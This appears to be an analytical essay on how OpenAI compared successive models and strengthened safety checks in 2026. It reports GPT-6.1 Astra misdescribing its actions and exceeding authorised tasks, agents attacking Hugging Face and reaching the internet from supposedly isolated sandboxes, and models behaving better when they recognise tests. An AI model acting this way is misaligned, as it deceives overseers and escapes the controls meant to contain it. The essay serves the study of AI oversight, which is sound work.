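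Such levels are little help in judging whether B is safer than A. Two models can both be at the High level while one is much more willing to act without permission. OpenAI has since added checks that depend on how people use a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a separate safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These checks fit premise 4 better, because a model with the same weights can face much harsher conditions at each stage.

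### A successor that failed the comparison

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work.

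The release tests measured the behaviour that had become worse, whereas no release test had measured sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also acted on the result, at some commercial cost. The public reports do not give the number of tests or the size of the difference, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

GPT-6.1 Astra did improve in one respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised actions. A model that gives up usually wastes someone's time, but one that carries on without permission can do more harm by deleting files or contacting outside services.

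GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful standard for comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. A successor that matched GPT-6 Astra on that test would still have been worse than the two earlier models. There was also little experience with GPT-6 Astra to rely on, because it was less than a month old, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

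OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. It can use its findings about GPT-6.1 Astra to decide what to test in those models, but the findings would not show that further training had fixed the problems. In November, the company still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

### The assumption that tests were isolated

Developers test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a model away from real systems. In July 2026, during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The harm occurred during testing, before any rule about public release could apply.

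A sandbox's record of containing ten weaker models is a poor reason to trust it with a more capable one. The record is evidence about models with similar abilities to those ten, and perhaps none of them could have escaped. A more capable model tests the sandbox in new ways. Ariane 4's flights were uninformative about Ariane 5 for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models intended for release. The company also isolated untrusted code more strictly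 and expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A second incident tested these arrangements on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, which was fast enough, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, which was too slow. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models with tools until it had more safeguards.

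Tests can also miss faults that appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, designed new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A comparison based on the old tests might have shown no difference between this model and its predecessor. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong, even if each step is as safe as before. If one step in 10,000 is harmful and steps are independent, a 20-step task has about a 0.2% chance of harm, and a 2,000-step task about 18%.

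OpenAI now says that developers should not rely on a sandbox alone. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, uses several layers of protection and has strong models try to break out. These measures should help, but the layers may not fail independently. If each of three layers fails once in 100 attempts, but a model that defeats one has a 50% chance of defeating each of the others, all three fail once in 400 attempts instead of once in a million. Break-out tests also go out of date, because a later version of the model may escape even if the tested one did not.

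### Safety cases for training

The day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". They ask developers to write a structured safety argument before a large run of reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the proposals into three parts:

- Alignment training aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. They should avoid rewarding it for cheating, and measure whether it can tell that it is being tested.
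- Containment keeps the model away from systems it should not reach. Developers should use versions of the model from the training run to look for gaps in the sandbox, and keep records that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring should detect nearly all harmful actions, alert someone on duty and pause the run before harm occurs.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review the argument and that each should be able to veto the run. Research managers would be responsible for the safety argument and incident response, with consequences for their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This would address the kind of delay seen on 20 September, provided the rule also covers alerts that staff acknowledge but do not resolve.

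A new model can seem safer than an old one because it recognises more tests. Suppose that the old model, A, breaks the rules in 2% of tests and never recognises one, while the new model, B, breaks them in only 1%. If B recognises 60% of the tests and always behaves well in those, all its violations come from the other 40%. It therefore breaks the rules in 2.5% of the tests it doesn't recognise, which is worse than A. Developers who compared only the averages would conclude that B was twice as safe. OpenAI's guidelines call for a limit on test recognition, above which developers should block the model.

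Another proposal addresses how one model's faults can spread to others. Developers often use a model to write training data for its successor or to score the successor's answers. OpenAI wants them to be able to trace these uses, so that they can undo the effects if the older model proves misaligned. Otherwise, withdrawing the older model would leave its influence in the successor. That influence would also make the older model's approval of the successor's answers weak evidence of safety, because the successor may have learned to give answers that the older model wrongly approves.

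The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by employees or the public. Six months earlier, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) had called for a rethink of the foundations of AI safety cases. A safety case covers only a given use and environment, so a release needs its own argument about users, tools and surroundings, even if there is already an argument that the training run was safe.

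The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. thezvi thinks the proposals would be a great improvement if companies fully carried them out, but doubts whether they would be enough. For example, giving several reviewers a veto makes a mistake less likely to pass only if they look for different problems and are free to say no. Managers at the same company may read the same summary and face the same pressure to release a model.

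### Proposals for common limits

By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing standards for all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

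OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The measure is attractive because it tends to improve steadily as models grow, which would give developers time to prepare.

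Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for deciding that old evidence has expired. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A new model could therefore have the same perplexity as the old one and be much better at planning an attack. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code, so a regulator who relied on them would have to trust the developer's measurement.
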